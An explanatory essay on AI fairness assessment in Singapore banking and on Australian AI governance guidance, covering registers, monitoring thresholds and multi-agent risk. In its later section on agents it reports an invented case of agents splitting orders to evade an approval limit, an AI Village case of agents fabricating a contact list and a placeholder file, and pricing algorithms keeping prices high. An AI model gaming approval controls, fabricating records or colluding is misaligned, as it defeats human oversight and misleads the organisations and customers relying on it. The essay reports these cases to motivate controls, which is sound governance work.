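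The team also considered foreign nationals, whose loan applications had a lower approval rate in the past. Jamieson and Lai reported that the bank would have rejected a larger share of foreign nationals' applications if the system had ignored nationality, though they didn't say how much larger. The team therefore judged that using nationality was justified. Jamieson and Lai mentioned lifting the threshold for foreign nationals as one way to correct the bias. If that means requiring a higher score before inviting someone to apply, the system would invite fewer foreign nationals, and the bank would refuse fewer of them. This is fairer only if being refused is worse than never being invited, which the bank would have to argue.

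The project team chose synthetic and open data for its case studies because a full assessment reveals a bank's priorities, its system's performance and details of its customers. The marketing case used synthetic data, so the credit-scoring case presumably used the open data. The banks checked that the examples were realistic by assessing similar systems internally. Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance* (2021) confirms that the developers applied the method to systems in use at two large banks, presumably HSBC and UOB. These trials suggest that a bank can carry out the assessment, but an outsider would need to see what the banks found and what they changed afterwards to know whether it leads to fairer decisions.

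### Can a bank assess itself?

A bank that defines fairness for itself, chooses its own measures and writes its own justifications could defend almost anything. In the loan example, it could define fairness as requiring the same predicted chance of repayment from everyone. The system might meet that standard and still approve 90% of good applicants in one group and 70% in the other.

McCalman did not address this objection directly, but his post contains a partial answer. He separated the question of whether a system does what its owners claim from that of what is fair in a given situation. An independent expert can judge whether the system does what the bank claims from the evidence in the assessment. The bank can open its view of what is fair to criticism by sharing parts of the assessment with the people affected, ethics panels, regulators or the public.

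The separation is useful because a bank that commits to a claim at the design stage can't easily change its definition of fairness after seeing the results, and critics have a specific claim to challenge. But the bank decides whether to share anything. McCalman hoped that institutions would publish some or all of their assessments, but the confidentiality that led the team to use synthetic data is a strong reason for them not to. Jamieson and Lai noted that the method placed no mandatory obligations on firms. Two banks and a subsidiary of an insurer also helped to write it, so firms that might have to undergo the assessment had a say in how demanding it would be.

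McCalman argued that no regulator had yet prescribed particular fairness measures and that doing so might be neither possible nor advisable. He may be right that a regulator shouldn't tell every lender which measure to equalise. But it would still help if MAS made the more modest demand that all lenders report the same few measures alongside the ones they chose, so that a lender could defend a 20-point gap but would have to disclose it.

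In a second phase, Swiss Re and Accenture refined the fairness assessment and applied it to insurance underwriting, according to The Asian Banker, while other teams wrote assessments for ethics, accountability and transparency. Gradient Institute was not in any of the four core teams. The consortium released software in February 2022 to automate the fairness measurements. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* describes a later version with an improved fairness assessment. By then the consortium had 31 members. This is good evidence that the industry found the work worth continuing, but it doesn't show that customers got fairer decisions.

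MAS also moved towards firmer expectations on 7 October 2026, when it issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They include clear accountability, management of risks throughout a system's life and from third-party AI, and effort in proportion to risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Matching effort to risk resembles the third pillar, but banks were already grading their models by risk before Veritas, so this doesn't show that MAS took the idea from the method. The requirements on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. If MAS's supervisors then ask to see a bank's fairness claims and are willing to reject weak ones, banks will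 face the outside check that the 2021 method left voluntary.

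## Accountability, controls and monitoring in Australian guidance

Few Australian organisations outside finance have a supervisor like MAS that might ask to see a fairness claim, so they rely more on general guidance about who is responsible for an AI system and what to check. McCalman's last signed contributions to such guidance are his two 2022 pieces on the metaverse.

In the April post for Gradient Institute, McCalman argued for conservative planning because the metaverse would combine virtual reality, digital commerce, social networks and AI, each powerful on its own. He expected the combination to make known harms worse. An AI system that now chooses which posts a user sees could, in a headset, control everything the user sees and hears. He also expected harms that nobody had thought of yet. He used social media as a precedent. Companies spread it around the world before anyone tried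 to clean up the damage, and by then a few large firms dominated the industry and were hard to regulate.

The argument is strongest for harms that are hard to undo. An organisation can learn from its mistakes if it can easily withdraw a product, but withdrawal is hard once millions of people depend on it. McCalman gave no rule for how large or how uncertain an effect must be before caution is worth the delay. Delay has drawbacks too, and anyone who planned heavily for a mass-market metaverse spent effort on harms that mostly haven't occurred.

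The New South Wales report that he co-wrote six months later is more practical. Lu and colleagues thought it might be premature to impose new governance on departments. They suggested a review committee of experts in fields such as cybersecurity, psychology, ethics and law, which would only give advice at first. Once projects moved beyond the pilot stage, the riskier ones could need its approval, as they already did under the state's AI Review Committee. They also explained why principles rarely settle a design decision. Stricter moderation of a virtual space protects people from abuse but silences more legitimate speech, and that conflict seldom appears in a list of principles.

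The committee is an example of *proportionate controls*, safeguards that are stronger and more expensive for systems that could do more harm. The same idea recurs in the later national guidance.

### From ten guardrails to six practices

*De-Risking Automated Decisions*, published by Gradient Institute in 2022, acknowledges McCalman but does not list him as an author. A 2023 report by the institute and the National AI Centre, a federal body that helps businesses adopt AI, covered ways to put Australia's AI ethics principles into practice. The two organisations then worked together on the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption*, published in October 2025. The institute helped develop the guidance's shorter version, Foundations, and its templates. All of this overlaps with McCalman's advice, but the overlap is not evidence that he influenced it, because naming an owner and monitoring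 a system after launch are standard risk management.

The guidance followed the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, which had ten guardrails. All ten subjects are still there, in six groups.

| Practice in 2025 | Subjects of the 2024 guardrails it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Accountability and governance |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Engaging the people affected; letting them challenge outcomes |
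| Measure and manage risks | Risk management |
| Share essential information | Telling users about AI; openness between suppliers and customers; record-keeping |
| Test and monitor | Testing and monitoring; data governance and security |
| Maintain human control | Human oversight |

Foundations is for organisations that are new to AI or use it in low-risk ways. It has thirteen actions for getting started and seventeen for later, which makes it manageable for a small firm. One senior leader takes charge of all AI at the start, but giving each system its own accountable owner and matching controls to risk come later. A firm whose first AI system screens job applicants should not wait to do either. The government directs firms with high-risk uses to a fuller version, but a firm must first recognise that its use is high-risk.

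### The six practices at an invented agency

Suppose a government agency wants an assistant built on a language model to answer the public's questions about welfare payments. The agency first names an accountable owner for it. The implementation version of the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* requires this person to have suitable skills, authority and resources, and to approve the launch in writing, with reasons, after seeing the test results. McCalman's ethics engineer could produce those results but should not approve the launch. The agency also agrees with its supplier on who monitors the model, who handles faults and who tells whom about changes.

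The next step is to write an *impact assessment* before the system is used, describing who it may benefit or harm and how. Someone who gets a wrong answer about eligibility might never apply for money they are owed. People with limited English may be more likely to get a wrong answer and less likely to notice it. The agency should talk to some of these people before launch and set up a complaints channel whose staff can fix problems.

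The agency then has to screen each use of the assistant separately for risk, because the same tool can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. In the Australian Government's example, a chatbot that answers simple questions in business hours, when staff can monitor it, is low-risk. The risk grows if the chatbot runs day and night without oversight and answers harder questions. The agency might therefore let the assistant give out office hours unsupervised, have staff review its answers about eligibility, and forbid it to decide claims.

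A full risk assessment in the Australian Government's implementation version also covers the consequences of not deploying a system. This is useful because callers, for example, may currently wait an hour for an answer that is also sometimes wrong.

The results go into an AI register, a single list of every AI system the organisation uses, including AI built into other products such as human resources software. Each entry records the system's owner, purpose, limitations, data, test results, risks and review dates. The screening identifies uses that need stronger controls, and a manager can use the register to check that those controls exist. For example, if the entry for eligibility questions has a high risk rating but no test results, the manager can stop the launch.

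Both tools depend on honest answers. A team in a hurry has a reason to rate its project as low-risk, and an employee's use of a chatbot on a personal phone won't appear in the register. The agency could have someone outside each team recheck a sample of the low ratings.

The agency must also tell callers that they are dealing with AI and what the AI can't do. Before launch, it asks the supplier for proof of testing and runs its own tests on realistic questions. To keep humans in control, it trains staff to recognise the assistant's failures, gives them a way to pause the assistant or return to an earlier version, and keeps enough people on the phones to manage without the assistant.

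### A monitoring rule for the assistant

The guidance leaves the numbers in a monitoring plan to each organisation. Suppose the agency tolerates errors in 2% of answers. Staff check 200 randomly chosen answers a week and investigate if they find nine or more errors. At the tolerated rate they would find four in an average week. If errors occur independently, the number found roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of fairly rare events. With an average of λ errors a week, the chance of finding nine or more is

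P(*X* ≥ 9) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!, with *k* running from 0 to 8.

For λ = 4 this is about 2%, so the agency would investigate a false alarm about once a year. If the true error rate rises to 5%, λ becomes 10, and the agency has about a 67% chance of detecting the rise within one week and an 89% chance within two. Changing the limit would change both the false alarm rate and the chance of missing a real rise.

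| Investigate at | False alarm in a week (2% errors) | Detection in one week (5% errors) | Detection within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 87% | 98% |
| 9 or more | 2% | 67% | 89% |
| 11 or more | 0.3% | 42% | 66% |

The choice of limit depends on how much harm a delay would do. If the assistant gives 10,000 answers a week, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% means 300 more wrong answers every week. That may be tolerable for questions about office hours but not for questions about eligibility, where the agency might accept a false alarm about every nine weeks in return for the lower limit.

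McCalman's warning about averages applies here. Suppose a tenth of the questions come from people with limited English, and the error rate in answers to them jumps to 20% while the rate for everyone else stays at 2%. The weekly sample would contain 7.6 errors on average, and staff would have only about a 35% chance of investigating in a given week. If they also checked 100 answers to this group each week and investigated at six errors, they would almost certainly catch the jump in the first week. The extra check would raise a false alarm in less than 2% of weeks.

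The rule also assumes that staff notice every error. If they miss a fifth of them, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the chance of detection in one week falls from 67% to about 41%. The agency can measure how many errors staff miss by adding known wrong answers to the sample and counting how many they catch. It also needs a separate rule for severity, because one answer that causes someone to lose their payments deserves an investigation even in a week with no other errors.

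### Several agents in one organisation

The enquiry assistant only answers questions, whereas an *LLM agent* is a large language model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software tools. It checks the results of its actions and changes course, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. Organisations may come to use many agents that pass work to each other. "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents," Caetano said when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the institute's July 2025 study.

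An invented case in that study, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, shows why. A retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in stock. When the cash agent delays orders, the stock agent marks them all as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets while the company loses its bulk discounts. A test of the stock agent alone would miss this, because without the cash agent there would be no delays and no approval limit to get around.

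Agents can also make the same mistakes. In another of the study's examples, five agents built on the same model check transactions for fraud, and all five miss a new scheme. If each agent had a 10% chance of missing it and their mistakes were independent, all five would miss it one time in 100,000. If they always made the same mistakes, all five would miss it one time in ten. Testing each agent alone would show a 10% miss rate in both cases. Real models fall between these extremes. The August 2026 follow-up from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

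The follow-up also describes a real failure in a public experiment called the AI Village. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. Another company's agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent this. Current models are much more capable, but a false record in a shared file can still mislead any agent that relies on that file.

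The institute's researchers therefore advise organisations to test the whole system in four stages. Agents first work through simplified simulations, then realistic tasks in an isolated environment, then a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, the organisation should find out why before continuing. The 2025 study also suggests multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, so a rate of 0.5% with a factor of four becomes an estimate of 2% in real use. The researchers give no formula for the factor, which depends on a judgement about how realistic the simulation was. They also warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once it is reduced.

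The researchers say an agent can't be accountable for what it does. The 2026 report recommends that each agent have a named owner who is accountable for its actions and for the limits on it. It also recommends checking permission again at each sensitive action, so that an agent without authority can't get another agent to act for it. Shutting down an agent should also shut down any agents it started. Reviewers need a limit on their workload, because people who face constant approval requests stop reading them properly.

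### Agents from different organisations

A company that controls all its agents can apply these measures itself. Once its agents deal with a supplier's, it can no longer inspect or correct everything that matters. For example, both agents might use a "deadline" field, one for the dispatch date and the other for the delivery date. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' report covers agreements between organisations that define such terms, require joint tests and settle disputes. On the open internet there may be no agreement, so the researchers' default is to distrust unknown agents and contain and verify every interaction.

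In mid-2026 the researchers' industry contacts seldom connected agents on purpose, which makes much of this advice preparation. But a company can end up in a multi-agent system without choosing to. If a customer sends an agent to deal with the company's service chatbot, two agents are interacting and the company controls only one.

### Can voluntary guidance work?

Organisations can ignore all this guidance, and those most likely to cause harm may also be the least likely to follow it. The institute's work on agents supports this concern. According to the 2026 report, when several organisations' agents draw on a shared resource, those that hold back lose out to those that don't, so the limits need enforcement. Voluntary restraint is even less reliable for pricing agents that learn to keep prices high, because the companies that deploy them profit at their customers' expense. In a study of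 German petrol stations cited in the report, margins rose by roughly 36% where two or three competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but the incentive would be the same.

Organisations also overestimate how responsibly they use AI. In the Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey for the National AI Centre, 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but this was correct for only 29%. The survey came before the 2025 guidance, so it can't measure uptake of the six practices, and there is still little public evidence of that uptake.

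There is still a reasonable case for flexibility. A rule detailed enough to enforce easily may not fit next year's technology. A detailed metaverse law from 2022, for example, would have regulated headsets but not the chatbots that became popular soon after. Identical duties for every use would also burden a shop that uses AI to draft emails as heavily as an agency that uses it to assess benefits.

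Existing law covers many of the harms. Employers can't lawfully use software to discriminate, and companies remain subject to consumer and privacy law. The implementation guidance refers organisations to the Australian Privacy Principles, the data breach notification scheme and reporting duties under the Online Safety Act. Agents may create new legal problems under existing law. Governance Institute of Australia's *AI agents* warns boards that greater autonomy raises the risk of unintended transactions or contracts.

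In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, nearly identical to the ten voluntary ones. The main difference was that organisations would have to demonstrate compliance through formal assessments. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, so a business does not break the law merely by ignoring the six practices. However, the government's policy on its own use of AI is mandatory for most federal agencies and now requires accountable owners and a register for the uses it covers. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will also require organisations under the Act to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information.

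Under that duty, people will learn that automated decisions exist, but not whether the decisions are any good. Existing law also applies mostly after harm has occurred, and someone who never learns why a system rejected them has little chance of bringing a case. The guidance encourages organisations to report serious incidents and near-misses, but companies have little reason to volunteer embarrassing failures, and the 2026 report notes that data on agent failures is scarce for this reason. If the law required organisations to report serious incidents in high-risk uses, regulators and other deployers could learn from them, and each organisation could still choose its own controls.
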